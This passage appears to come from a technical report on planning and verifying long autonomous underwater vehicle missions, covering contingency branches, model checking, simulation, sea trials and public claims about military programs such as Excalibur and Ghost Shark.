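| Onboard planner that moves on after one blocked line | 11 hours | 45 | 3.1 days |

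The plain script does badly, but adding a single branch recovers most of the lost time. The onboard planner saves only another 11 hours. It would save more if something happened that nobody had foreseen, though replanning ashore would limit the delay to about three days, the time between surfacings. The staff can also telephone the fishing fleet, ask when it will haul in the nets, and schedule the second attempt accordingly.

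For this survey, the staff should load a script with the branch and have a planner ashore revise it at each surfacing, with a person approving the changes. They can rehearse this with a shadow vehicle, as GALE's pilots did. If no message arrives, the vehicle carries on with the script it has. At GALE's early success rate, two transfers in a row would fail only about 1% of the time if failures were independent, but bad weather tends to cause several in a row. Every revised script should therefore run to the recovery point, in case it is the last one to get through.

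The choice depends on whether the vehicle is allowed to use its radio. If the navy didn't want it to transmit, as it might not on a surveillance mission, the staff couldn't count on learning about trouble and sending a new plan. An onboard planner would then be more useful, at least for the survey lines.

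## Checking the mission plan before launch

Once the staff have put the cable survey's script, its extra branch, and all the limits and fallbacks into files for the vehicle, they can check these files in five ways. It makes sense to start with the quickest, because a mistake that a program can find in a second could otherwise waste a week at sea.

| Check | Cable survey error it can find | Error it would miss |
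|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A missing brace or a misspelled setting | A waypoint on dry land |
| Completeness | A goal with no next step after a constraint violation | A next step that leads to the wrong goal |
| Simulation | A vehicle that turns back and forth at the battery threshold | A fault that needs rare timing |
| Model checking | A run in which ships block every surfacing and the vehicle never gets a fix | A current stronger than the model allows |
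| Trial at sea | A sonar that can't detect the nets | A fault that appears in the third week |

### Format, numbers and gaps

A syntax check compares a file with the rules of its format, so it would miss the mistyped longitude in MBARI's 2011 script. To catch that error, a program needs data on where the vehicle may go.

In *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026), researchers describe such a program for a vehicle with a faulty rudder, whose new plans come from a large language model (software that generates text). Before a plan reaches the controls, a solver tests whether the vehicle can physically follow it and whether each waypoint *w* is far enough inside the permitted area:

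d(w) ≥ d_safe

Here d(w) is the distance from waypoint w to the nearest edge of the area, and d_safe is a safety margin. The area is a convex polygon, so a straight leg between two waypoints that keep the margin also keeps it. Turns can bulge outward, so the solver tests points along each arc. If forbidden waters formed a hole inside the cable survey's area, a leg between two acceptable waypoints could cross the hole, so the staff would also have to test points along every leg.

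A completeness check looks for gaps in the plan, such as an outcome with no next step, a mode in which no behavior sets the depth, or a variable with no starting value. Earlier steps must also meet each step's preconditions.

*A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026) scored plans written by language models on preconditions, on whether they would complete the mission, and on whether they contained redundant or contradictory steps. On a simple inspection mission, the best language model scored 100% on preconditions and completion. After testing a more complicated mission, the researchers concluded that their planning software needed more work. They ran only five tests per mission, and a planner that fails 45% of the time would still pass all five about 5% of the time.

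### Reading every path

A plan can be complete and still be wrong, so the Naval Postgraduate School has a person rehearse it at a keyboard. In *Recursive Goal Refinement and Iterative Task Abstraction for Top-Level Control*, McGhee, Brutzman and Davis (2012) tried all 18 possible sequences of success and failure in a five-goal example mission. The mission continued the same way whether the search of Area B and the meeting with the second vehicle succeeded or failed. Ignoring the outcomes of those two goals cut the number of sequences to six.

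They agreed that all six sequences matched what they had intended when they wrote the orders, but after reading them they questioned the rule that sends the vehicle home after a failed sample. If the purpose was to get a sample, it might make more sense to go home after succeeding. They decided that only a higher authority could settle this, which is a good reason to have the commander read the sequences too. They also suggest that the highest-ranking person at the test could take legal responsibility for authorizing the orders.

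McGhee and colleagues put the method's practical limit at five or six goals, because the number of sequences grows roughly exponentially with the number of goals. With three possible outcomes per goal, five goals give at most 3⁵ = 243 sequences. The cable survey's graph has only 69, because some outcomes skip goals.

Faults increase the number of possible sequences much faster. If the mapping sonar, velocity log and GPS receiver can each be working or broken, there are 2³ = 8 fault states. If each goal can start in any of these states and have any of three outcomes, it has 24 combinations, and five goals give up to 24⁵ sequences, about 8 million. The cable survey's graph would have 1.8 million, which would take more than three years to read without a break at one minute each.

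Staff can turn a complicated goal into a small mission of its own and test it separately, as long as the rest of the mission depends only on the goal's outcome. McGhee (2020) wrote code to search all the paths of a published mission. Programs can list millions of sequences, but people still have to decide which ones are wrong. If the orders contain loops, there may be infinitely many sequences unless the staff limit the number of repeats or the time.

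### Simulation and the Remote Agent tests

Running the vehicle's software against a simulated vehicle and sea can show how timers, limits and behaviors work together, which is hard to judge from the orders alone. NASA's tests of Remote Agent show how much simulation can find and what it can miss.

The most realistic ground platforms were scarce and ran only in real time. On one of them the team managed just ten tests in four weeks. Nayak and colleagues explain how the team spread its tests over platforms of rising fidelity:

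| Platform | Equipment | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Ordinary processors and the team's own simulators, at up to seven times real speed | Hundreds of variations in goals, starting conditions and faults |
| Low | The spacecraft's type of processor, with the same simulators | The same variations |
| Medium | Flight processor, memory and data bus, with the project's official simulators | Six of the likeliest or most serious fault scenarios |
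| High | Flight computers connected to spare flight hardware | The planned scenarios, timing and spacecraft safety |

Nayak and colleagues report that the cheap platforms exposed more than 800 bugs in six months. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, so the two groups probably counted differently. The six scenarios on the medium platform exposed no bugs. This supports doing most testing on cheap equipment, at least for errors in the software's logic. The cable survey's staff would need simulation faster than real time, since a 29-day mission takes about four days to simulate at seven times real speed.

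The choice of variations also affects which faults the tests find. For the planner, the team chose test cases that covered every pair of values for any two settings. Suppose the cable survey's staff vary the current, the battery capacity and the position of the nets, with three values each. There are 27 combinations, but nine well-chosen runs cover every pair. A fault that occurs only with one particular combination of all three values has a one-in-three chance of appearing in those nine runs. The team's pairwise tests missed a planner problem of this kind, which depended on the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation session and the length of a turn.

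Late in the project, the team searched the planner's model for moments when a slightly different start time would change the structure of the plan. They found 25 and wrote 88 tests at, near or between them. These exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times. The cable survey has similar moments, such as the latest time the vehicle can start another line and still surface for its fix on schedule.

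From January 1999 a board voted on each proposed software change and rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten. Every repair altered software that had already passed its tests, and the team had little time to repeat them. The board often left a bug in place and restricted the scenario to avoid it. The cable survey's staff would face the same choice if someone found a small error the night before launch.

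### The fault that appeared in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. An earlier problem with the spacecraft had used up time, so the project skipped a 12-hour trial run and went straight to the two-day test. The planner soon searched for a plan in a different order than it had on the ground, because the spacecraft's file of asteroid targets differed from the one the team had tested. The resulting plan was still correct. The cable survey's staff could catch a mismatch like this before launch by comparing the files on the vehicle with the tested ones.

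At about 7 a.m. the next day, the team realized that Remote Agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop. Two threads, parts of the program that run at the same time, were in a deadlock, each waiting for an event that only the other could supply. The programmers had left a gap in the code that caused a deadlock if the wrong thread got there first, which happened in flight.

JPL reported that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on the ground without seeing this bug. If those runs had represented flight conditions, the chance of the bug appearing in any one run would probably have been below 0.1%, since a bug with a 0.1% chance per run would go unseen in 3,000 runs only about 5% of the time. So either the flight was very unlucky or its conditions differed from those on the ground. Havelund and colleagues favor the second explanation, because the testers hadn't anticipated the conditions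 that triggered the bug.

The team queried the stuck software with low-level commands, stopped the test, and found the cause by late afternoon. About 70% of the objectives were complete. In about 10 hours overnight, they designed and tested a six-hour scenario for the rest, along with a patch for the bug. The project accepted the scenario but rejected the patch because it considered the patch too little tested for a bug that was unlikely to recur. During the six-hour run on 21 May, supporting software failed to confirm a change in the engine's state. Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up and went on to meet the remaining objectives.

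The survey vehicle would have no human controllers to rescue it from a deadlock. Its standby helm would take over only if the deadlock also stopped the main helm's heartbeat. That might not happen, since most of Remote Agent was still running normally when its executive got stuck.

### Searching every state

Model checking can find a rare sequence of events that no tester thought of. Someone first writes a model, a simplified description of the system as states and the steps between them, and a property it should satisfy, such as "the vehicle always gets home or aborts". A program then searches every state the model can reach, and if the property fails, it prints the steps that lead to the failure.

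The program needs to visit each state only once, however many sequences lead to it. The five goals and eight fault states produce up to 8 million sequences but only 40 states, plus the endings. But each new variable multiplies the number of states, a problem known as state explosion. Adding the battery level in 100 steps makes 4,000 states, and then adding the number of days since the last fix, from 0 to 5, makes 24,000.

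NASA had tried the method on Remote Agent two years before the flight. Havelund and colleagues took part of its Smart Executive, about 3,000 lines of code, and wrote a 500-line model of it for a model checker called SPIN. The search found five errors, and the developers acknowledged that testing would probably have missed them. One worked like this:

1. A monitoring thread checks that the spacecraft's condition matches what its current tasks need, and finds no problem.
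2. It checks whether anything has changed in the meantime. Nothing has, so its next step is to wait for a signal.
3. Before the wait begins, something breaks and another part of the program sends the signal.
4. The thread starts waiting, having missed the signal, and the fault goes unnoticed.

The fix is to keep other threads from running between the check and the wait. The bug that occurred in flight had the same form but was in a different part of the code. SPIN searched each model in at most 20 seconds, but writing the models took about 12 person-weeks. That effort may explain why the models covered only part of the program.

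### Autosub 6000 with faults added

Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues, in *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle*, applied model checking to the design of a whole vehicle, Autosub 6000. A compiler converted a 15,000-line engineering model of the vehicle into a discrete model, in which a quantity such as battery power has a few states instead of a continuous range. The model had 27 interacting parts, including the mission controller, the obstacle sonar, the sea and a person watching from the ship.

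The team and the vehicle's engineers chose 13 faults, such as low battery power or an obstacle maneuver that goes on too long. Another program automatically inserted them into the model. It could make a fault constant or let it start and stop at random times, so the search covered both healthy and faulty runs.

The team then wrote 85 properties. In slightly simplified notation, one of them is:

AG((¬VAF ∧ PL) → AF mte1)

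AG means "in every reachable state", and AF means "on every path, sooner or later". VAF means that the vehicle looks faulty to the person on the ship, PL means that its power has run low, and mte1 is a state in which the mission controller ends the mission. The formula therefore requires that a vehicle with low power and no visible fault always end its mission sooner or later.

The model could reach about 47 billion states. The model checker, MCMAS, tested all 85 properties in just under two hours on a computer with 2 GB of memory. The low-power property held, and so did one requiring that whenever the sonar detects an obstacle, the detection reaches the avoidance software.

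When the mission controller reaches mte1, it can determine that either the power is low or obstacle avoidance has failed, but not which. Ezekiel and colleagues present this as successful diagnosis, but on the cable survey it would be a reason to change the design, since a vehicle should go home if its power is low but try another line if its current one is blocked.

The search exposed mistakes in the team's model, which they corrected, but they describe no fault in the vehicle. The study is good evidence that model checking can handle a real vehicle's design, but weaker evidence that it would prevent a loss.

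Reducing a continuous quantity to a few states can also hide errors. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), the model checker couldn't be used on an underwater vehicle's safety component because the component's parameters were real numbers, so researchers used a theorem prover, software that checks logical proofs, to show that the component could never deadlock. In *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), people wrote only the requirements for a National Oceanography Centre vehicle, and language models helped produce the rest of the design and verification material. This could save much of the modeling work, but a mistake in the requirements could carry through to everything generated from them.

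### Deadlines and probabilities

To check properties that depend on time, *Modeling and Safety Analysis of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles Behaviors* (2024) proposes modeling a vehicle's behavior as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. It adds an observer, a small automaton that can detect when the vehicle breaks a timing rule. For the cable survey, the observer's clock would restart at every position fix, and the observer would enter an error state if the clock passed 72 hours. A model checker would look for any run that reaches the error state. If the model included MOOS-IvP's periodic-surfacing behavior, the checker would find one, because that behavior can stay blocked for any length of time.

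The staff already know that ships could block every surfacing, so they would also want to know how likely that is. Probabilistic model checking can calculate that probability. *Formal Modelling and Analysis of a Self-Adaptive Robotic System* (2023) used it to estimate how long a simplified underwater vehicle's mission would last and how much energy it would use.

Under the earlier fallback, the survey vehicle goes home after three failed days without a fix. Suppose an attempt fails 10% of the time. If failures are independent, three in a row happen 0.1% of the time, and over five planned fixes the chance of going home early is about 0.5%. But bad weather tends to last. If an attempt fails 60% of the time after a failed day, the chance for each fix rises to 3.6% and the total to about 17%. A commander might accept the fallback at 0.5% and reject it at 17%.

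### A model checker that writes the plan

In *GRAVITAS* (2019), Bride, Dong and colleagues used a model checker as the planner. They describe the vehicle's possible moves, and the program searches for a state in which the vehicle has surveyed its areas and reached its recovery point. The steps that lead to such a state, if one exists, become the plan. The program can also search for the steps that earn the most reward after subtracting a penalty for energy use. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a trend toward generating plans directly from formal specifications, and cites an underwater vehicle that collects data from sensor networks as one use of the probabilistic version.

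Bride and colleagues tested the planner on a chip used in a customized REMUS-100, a small torpedo-shaped vehicle. Choosing the order of five survey areas took 0.16 seconds. When the planner also had to choose where to enter and leave each area, three areas took 3.2 seconds, four took 40 and five took 291. They concluded that full planning was practical only for small numbers of areas.

In a later simulation, a vehicle was to survey three areas. During the first, an unexpected current raised energy use to 62% above the estimate. The software adjusted its estimate and dropped one of the two remaining areas, and the vehicle reached its recovery point. This is the remedy suggested earlier for a wrong power figure in the model. However, the software replanned only at the end of each area, so it couldn't have helped a vehicle whose battery ran out partway through one.

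They also suggest having a faster planner propose a plan and then testing only that plan against the verified model, which takes much less time than searching every alternative. The cable survey's staff could do this ashore whenever the vehicle surfaces and they revise its script.

### What a proof covers

Bride and colleagues proved that their model never produces a plan in which the vehicle hits an obstacle, runs out of battery, or surfaces within 3 units of a hostile vessel. These guarantees depend on how the model represents the mission. In their printed code, each move puts the vehicle directly at its destination. The obstacle property only compares the vehicle's position with the obstacles' positions, so a plan could cross a fishing net between two points and still satisfy the property.

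The printed energy rule also looks wrong. It allows a move if the remaining energy is at least the distance to the next point, but it should use that distance multiplied by the energy needed per meter. If traveling a meter takes more than one unit of energy, the vehicle could start a move that it can't finish. This may be a mistake only in the printed version.

Bride and colleagues acknowledge that they also did not verify the step in which separate software turns the plan into a smooth path for the vehicle to follow. *Safe-ROS* (2025) explains that traditional model checking verifies a model of the system, while newer tools can check the paths a program actually takes. Even the newer tools can't show whether a vehicle's sonar detects nets, and they would not have found the manufacturing and assembly faults that the inquiry into Autosub2's loss considered its most likely cause.

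A proof also depends on assumptions about the world. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) shows that a simulated pipeline-inspection vehicle was safe as long as two assumptions held. The paper then gives the vehicle's fin a 33% chance of sticking, which limits its turns and breaks one of the assumptions. Its method monitors the assumptions while the vehicle runs and estimates how far to trust the proof. For the cable survey, the staff could list the strongest current, largest position error and highest power use that their proofs assume, and have the vehicle check its measurements against those limits.

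Finally, a proof covers only the properties on the list. A vehicle that never left the dock would satisfy every rule about what must never happen. The staff therefore also need properties that state what the vehicle must achieve, such as mapping five neighboring lines from end to end if there are no faults and the nets leave room. But the model checker can't determine whether five lines are enough for the engineers to choose a cable route.

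Few developers seem to use these methods. In the survey *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), automated model analysis was the least used way to check autonomous functions, at 3%, compared with 20% for simulation-based testing. The question received 34 responses.

### Trials at sea

The staff need trials to measure the assumed values in the models, including power use on survey lines, position drift and the sonar's detection range for nets. Trials also test the parts that simulations usually simplify, such as connectors, seals and radio links.

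A short trial is unlikely to reveal faults that take weeks to appear. Suppose a fault occurs at random, on average once in 700 hours, about the length of the cable survey. It has a 63% chance of appearing during the mission, but only a 7% chance in a two-day trial. The staff would need about 1,600 hours of trials, more than twice the length of the mission, to have a 90% chance of seeing it.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), on developmental testing, recommends combining evidence from simulations and live tests. It also recommends assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link each claim about a system to the evidence for it. The department warns that the performance of black-box software and artificial intelligence is unknown in untested scenarios.

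For the cable survey, the staff could start with a day near the base, then run several days of survey lines over real nets, and finish with a week offshore with a ship nearby. After each trial they would enter the measured values in the orders and the models and repeat the cheaper checks. If the vehicle drew 2.1 kW instead of 1.5, for example, the staff would learn before launch that every plan for a full 14-day survey fails the energy check.

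## Long-endurance undersea programs and what their sponsors say about autonomy

The cable survey is a made-up example, but several governments are paying for uncrewed vehicles that might one day carry out missions that long. Britain has Excalibur, Australia has Ghost Shark, and the United States has Manta Ray and Orca. Their sponsors often promise long missions and autonomy, but none of the announcements described below gives the length of a submerged trial, and few explain what the vehicle decides for itself.

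### Britain's 2019 competition

In 2019 the Ministry of Defence's innovation fund, the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), offered up to £2.5 million to a company that could fit an existing crewed submersible with an autonomous control system. The Royal Navy wanted to use the test vehicle to learn what such vehicles could do. According to DASA's *Competition document* (2019), the finished system should operate independently for at least three months, up to 3,000 nautical miles from its launch point, with a payload of 2 tonnes.

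The demonstration at the end of the first stage was far easier. The vehicle had to dive to a set depth, follow waypoints, run for 24 hours, avoid simple obstacles away from shallow water, and drop a 250 kg payload. Longer missions would come in a second stage of up to two years, along with tests of the ability to "task, re-task, and abort remotely". DASA ruled out proposals that relied on constant remote control. The Navy therefore wanted a vehicle that could work alone between messages but still accept new orders.

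Three example missions give an idea of what those orders would contain:

| Mission | What the vehicle does alone | Contact with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gather intelligence | Travels to an area and watches passing ships for up to three months | Reports a vessel of interest, then keeps watching |
| Guard against submarines | Patrols a set area for up to three months, recognizes a target by its sound and identifies it as hostile | Reports, then resumes the patrol or receives a new task |
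| Place a sensor on the seabed | Travels to the edge of the area, and later places the sensor and leaves | Waits near the surface for a "go code" before entering, and sends a "complete code" afterward |

None of these missions requires the vehicle to choose between goals, so a script with contingency branches could handle most of each mission. An onboard planner might find better routes or patrol patterns, but the missions don't need one. Identification would be harder to script, since the staff would have to turn "of interest" into a test on sonar, radio or camera data. A mistake would do limited damage in these examples because the vehicle only reports what it finds.

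In the sensor mission, people decide whether the vehicle enters the area. DASA didn't specify how long the vehicle should wait for the code or what it should do if none arrived. The staff would have to write those instructions before a real mission.

MSubs, a company in Plymouth, won the competition and converted its crewed submersible S201, which is 9 meters long and weighs 8.9 tonnes. Janes, a defense publisher, dates the company's £1 million contract to September 2019. According to the UK government's *£2.5-million investment in XL autonomous submarine development*, the vehicle has a range of 3,000 nautical miles, and submarines of this type could work without a crew for up to three months.

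Those figures match the competition's requirements much better than they match the vehicle. In January 2023 the UK government's *Dstl and DASA research underpins Royal Navy maritime autonomy* listed S201's endurance as up to 48 hours and its top speed as 12 knots. Even if it could hold top speed for all 48 hours, it would cover only 576 nautical miles, less than a fifth of the range that officials had announced. The maker, MSubs, was already giving the 48-hour figure on its website in 2020, according to Overt Defense's *Unmanned Submarines in the Royal Navy*.

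S201 made its first autonomous dives a little over a year after the conversion began. In 2022 it towed a sonar array off Portugal in an anti-submarine exercise. The UK government said S201 shared its autonomous control system with the Mayflower, a surface vessel that crossed the Atlantic. That crossing is weak evidence that the system can handle long underwater missions, because a surface vessel can use GPS and radio the whole way.

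### Excalibur

MSubs then built Excalibur under a £15.4 million contract awarded in November 2022. The UK government's *£15.4 million contract for first cutting-edge Navy crewless submarine* described the project, called Cetus, as the first step toward an operational autonomous submarine that could work with crewed submarines or independently. Excalibur is 12 meters long and displaces 19 tonnes. According to the government's *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing*, the Royal Navy has never tested a larger uncrewed underwater vessel.

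In July 2025, during an exercise with Australia, operators at a center there controlled Excalibur while it was submerged in British waters. The Royal Navy (2025) called this a successful test of its ability to communicate with the vehicle. The Maritime Executive's *AUKUS Partners Test-Fire Torpedo From Drone Submarine off Scotland* (2026) pointed out that nobody had made clear what technology the operators used or how they kept track of the vehicle's surroundings. The signal presumably reached Excalibur by acoustic modem or through an antenna or buoy near the surface, and a vehicle on a covert mission couldn't always count on either. The test is therefore relevant to changing a vehicle's orders remotely, as the 2019 competition had asked, but it provides little evidence of how well Excalibur would carry out its original orders if no message could get through.

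Excalibur also carried an experimental atomic clock to sea. The UK government expects such clocks to improve navigation and let submarines stay submerged longer. The Maritime Executive went further, saying this clock allowed accurate inertial navigation over much longer periods. Neither source gave a measured position error. A better clock wouldn't help the cable survey much, because most of the survey's drift comes from errors in measuring speed and heading.

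On 13 September 2026, Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 torpedo at a test range in Scotland. The U.S. Navy said the launch validated the weapon's mechanical, electrical and software integration, according to a press release quoted in Military Times' *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (2026). The Maritime Executive described the firing as remote. Neither account describes Excalibur choosing a target or deciding to fire, so the test shouldn't count as evidence for autonomous attack. The U.S. Navy plans a follow-up called Project CUTLASS, which will use a vehicle from the American defense company Anduril and cover command and control and tactics. That project would have to settle who decides to fire and on what information.

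British officials describe autonomy as something they still have to prove. The UK government says the project aims to "build trust in Autonomy". In *CETUS Trials and Evaluation* (2025), the Submarine Delivery Agency announced that it intended to pay MSubs £10.5 million for trials to "de-risk underwater autonomy" and to test payloads. The first trials were to repeat those of S201, which is sensible because turning ability, power use and sonar performance may differ on a vehicle with twice the displacement. The Navy had originally planned to operate Excalibur itself, but the agency now planned to have a company do it.

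The Royal Navy formally received Excalibur in December 2025. By then the vehicle had passed many acceptance trials and exceeded several design specifications, though the UK government didn't say which ones it exceeded. In *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy*, Barton expected sea trials to last until 2027. The Submarine Delivery Agency can extend the MSubs contract to May 2028.

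### Ghost Shark

Australia moved from prototypes to a fleet much faster. Its navy and defense scientists began working with Anduril's Australian branch in 2022 under a jointly funded A$140 million program. They used a smaller American-made vehicle, the 2.8-tonne Dive-LD, for early testing. *Ghost Shark Mission Zero*, published by ASCA, the defense innovation agency that ran the program, says the first of three prototypes was delivered in April 2024.

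In September 2025 the Australian government signed an A$1.7 billion contract for a fleet of Ghost Shark undersea vehicles. In *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles*, Defense Minister Marles said the fleet was for intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and strike, "stealthily and at long range". He expected dozens of vehicles over five years, according to AAP's *Ghost Shark submarine drones to bolster Australian navy*.

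The first of that fleet arrived in January 2026, according to *Otkrivene tri dosad čuvane tajne* on the Croatian news site N1. In April, *حرب بلا وجوه.. الشبح القرش يدخل الخدمة ويغيّر قواعد الحرب البحرية* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that Ghost Shark had entered operational service and that the Australian navy had set up a special unit, with a control center, for its uncrewed vehicles. In October the vehicles joined an exercise with British and American forces off southern California.

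That month the defense industry minister, Pat Conroy, also announced approval of three payloads: up to 12 naval mines, equipment for special forces, and flying drones that can scout or carry explosives. UA.News' *Australia approves equipping Ghost Shark with mines and drones* reports that the approvals followed closed trials, so outsiders can't judge how much of each mission the vehicle performed alone. The vehicle's size is also uncertain. *Scende in campo il "Ghost shark*, in the Italian newspaper il Giornale, put the length at almost six meters, but Baird Maritime's *Ghost Shark* noted that the detailed specifications weren't public.

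il Giornale also reported that Anduril's Lattice software would control propulsion, navigation and the vehicle's mission decisions. That would cover most of the layers between the orders and the propeller. The newspaper didn't explain whether the mission decisions come from a script, a set of rules or a planner, and staff would need to know that before they could judge which orders to write.

The maker has been more specific about minelaying. David Goodrich, who heads Anduril Australia, told reporters that Ghost Shark would lay mines autonomously, accurately and safely, at much lower cost and risk than a surface ship or a crewed vessel, according to N1. Autonomous minelaying might not require a planner, since the staff could load a list of positions and have the vehicle release a mine at each.

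The claimed accuracy depends on navigation. With the drift assumed for the cable survey, Ghost Shark would lay its mines about 1 km from their intended places after 1,000 km without a fix. They might then leave the channel open, or block one that friendly ships use. The orders would need a constraint against releasing any mine while the estimated position error exceeds a set limit, and a branch that specifies what to do with the mines if the vehicle can't get a fix.

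Strikes with flying drones would also require identifying the targets, and the accounts of the October announcement don't specify whether people, the drones or Ghost Shark's own software would do that.

### Manta Ray and Orca

The U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started the Manta Ray program in 2020 to develop vehicles for long missions. Two companies reached its second phase. Northrop Grumman built a full-scale prototype, and PacMar Technologies worked on a system for harvesting energy at sea.

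DARPA's *Manta Ray UUV Prototype Completes In-Water Testing* (2024) describes the prototype's trials off Southern California in February and March 2024. The vehicle operated underwater using all its means of propulsion and steering (buoyancy changes, propellers and control surfaces). Northrop Grumman had shipped it from Maryland in sections and assembled it near the test site. DARPA's program manager, Kyle Woerner, said the tests showed that the vehicle was ready to advance toward real-world operations. The tests support that claim for handling and assembly, but DARPA did not report on reliability, energy use or decision-making, which a month-long mission would also test. At the time, the agency was discussing further testing with the Navy.

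In *Beneath the Surface*, an article for the vehicle's maker, Northrop Grumman, Pulver lists "spotty communications" among the difficulties of undersea missions, along with pressure, cold and power supply. Pulver writes that DARPA's original request focused on energy, including power, efficiency and fueling.

Orca is the U.S. Navy's own extra-large vehicle. Overt Defense reported that in February 2019 the Navy awarded Boeing a contract for four Orcas, based on the company's Echo Voyager. This account has no source on how Manta Ray or Orca plans its missions, or on Orca's size, endurance or trials, though such sources may well exist.

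### Endurance promised by governments and makers

Leaving Orca aside, the published claims about endurance look like this:

| Vehicle | Government | Maker | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| S201 | 3,000 nautical miles (2020); up to 48 hours (2023) | 48 hours | Repeats both |
| Excalibur | Up to 1,000 miles in one mission (planned, 2022) | No figure | Over 30 days submerged |
| Ghost Shark | "Long range"; targets thousands of nautical miles from Australia | No figure | "Long endurance" |
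| Manta Ray | "Long-duration, long-range" | Long missions, no figure | No figure |

Excalibur's reported range and endurance could both be right. To cover 1,000 miles (about 1,600 km) over the 30 days reported in Army Recognition's *UK Excalibur Unmanned Submarine first sea trial strengthens AUKUS Maritime projection*, the vehicle would have to average about 0.6 m/s or spend much of its time parked. That could suit the intelligence mission in the 2019 competition, where it would mostly watch and listen, but not the cable survey, which needs 2,000 km of travel just to get to the area and back. The UK government said extra batteries could increase the range.

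Ghost Shark's range is less clear. Conroy's phrase, "thousands of nautical miles", means at least 2,000, which would take 29 days one way at the cable survey's speed of 1.5 m/s. But he may have been including distance the vehicle would travel aboard a ship.

DARPA plans to save energy by shipping Manta Ray close to where it will work. The vehicle can then glide efficiently, and Atlas News' *DARPA Releases Photos of Manta Ray Autonomous UUV* (2024) cites DARPA as saying it can anchor to the seafloor and hibernate at low power. Such a vehicle could wait out the fishing nets in the cable survey for weeks, but its orders would have to specify what wakes it, such as a date, a sound or a battery level.

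Energy harvesting would also change the turn-back rule. On the cable survey, the battery only runs down, so the vehicle goes home at 647 kWh. If it could recharge at sea, it might do better to stop and wait at that point. The staff would then need to set how long it may wait and how much energy it must gain in that time, with the vehicle heading home if it falls short.

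## Where instructions given before launch run out

A vehicle can do the wrong thing even when its orders pass every check. It may meet an event that nobody listed, its orders may depend on a term it can't judge, the mission's purpose may change after launch, or two goals that nobody ranked may conflict. The staff could add more contingency branches, use a better onboard planner, or state the purpose in more general terms, but none of these solves all four problems.

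### An event nobody listed

Suppose that on the ninth day of the cable survey, an underwater landslide reshapes seabed that the vehicle mapped in the first week. No sensor fails, and the vehicle stays within its limits. Its software counts the survey lines there as finished, so the vehicle carries on and returns with a map that is partly wrong.

The staff can write a branch for the symptoms of a landslide even if they haven't thought of the landslide itself. Many different events produce the same few symptoms, such as a late arrival, a battery that drains too fast, or two readings that disagree, and the vehicle has only a few possible responses. The failure arrows in the Naval Postgraduate School's graphs work in a similar way, since the vehicle follows them after any problem that stops a goal, foreseen or not. The landslide doesn't trigger a failure arrow because no goal fails.

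To catch a landslide that happens during the survey, the vehicle could end with a 12 km pass across all 60 lines, which takes 2.2 hours, and compare each depth with its earlier measurement. But each position estimate may be wrong by up to 0.9 km, so two readings with the same recorded position may come from points 1.8 km apart. Where the seabed slopes 1 meter in 50, the readings could differ by 36 meters without any landslide, so the check would catch only larger changes.

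Once the vehicle had noticed the change, an onboard planner could schedule the damaged lines again if its model allowed a finished line to become unfinished, but few people writing a survey model would think of that. A broader goal, such as "The map must be accurate when the survey ends", works better because it covers landslides, sensor faults and mistakes on the first pass without naming them. The vehicle still can't tell whether it has met that goal without making the extra pass, so the broader wording helps mainly because it might prompt the staff to add one.

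### A term the vehicle can't judge

A staff might order a vehicle to report any boat in distress and also give it the Naval Postgraduate School's example rule that a vehicle must keep 1,000 meters from any ship it detects. On the sixth day, the vehicle surfaces for a position fix, and its camera shows a small fishing boat 500 meters away, drifting with its engine off. The crew may be resting beside their nets, or they may need help. The vehicle can apply the distance rule but can't tell whether the boat is in distress, so it leaves without reporting the boat.

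Adding branches to the program helps with the obvious cases. Sailors have standard distress signals, such as flares and radio calls, so that strangers will recognize them. A program can detect some of these signals, but a crew that is unconscious or has lost power sends none.

An image-recognition program might judge the less obvious cases. The Naval Postgraduate School's group keeps artificial intelligence out of the top level of control, but it accepts even experimental AI inside a single behavior, because the goal above that behavior still ends in success, failure or a constraint violation. However, most of the program's alarms could be false. Suppose one drifting boat in 500 is in distress, and the program flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 drifting boats, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 499, so about one alarm in 29 would be real.

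A planner has to take the program's estimate as given, but it can plan actions to improve that estimate, such as waiting ten minutes at the surface or moving to get a second view. A broader goal such as "help anyone in danger" would make things worse, because the whole mission would then depend on judging who is in danger, which the vehicle can't do.

The staff can still choose a response that allows for the vehicle's poor judgment. If the vehicle had to stand by each flagged boat for a day, it would spend 29 days on average for every boat that needed help. If it only sends a photograph and a position ashore, each alarm takes a few minutes, and a person decides what to do.

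### A purpose that changed after launch

On the eighth day the telephone company drops the preferred corridor and chooses a route through the other half of the area. The vehicle's sensors cannot detect this decision. A branch in its instructions needs a condition the vehicle can observe, so the only useful one here is the arrival of a message. A better planner would pursue the old purpose more efficiently, perhaps by saving two days for a second attempt at the corridor the company has dropped.

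The commander's broader purpose, to make it possible to choose a cable route, still holds after the change. Loading that purpose into the vehicle wouldn't tell it about the company's decision, but it could lead the staff to choose orders that remain useful under several purposes. For instance, the vehicle could map every third line across the whole area, then fill the gaps in two more passes. This would add about 24 km of travel between lines, or four and a half hours.

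By the fifth day, the vehicle would have strips covering a third of the seabed in both halves. If it had mapped the corridor first, it would have covered only about a seventh of the other half by the eighth day, even without any nets. The disadvantage is that if the purpose doesn't change and the vehicle has to leave early, the commander would have gaps everywhere instead of one finished corridor.

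### Goals that nobody ranked

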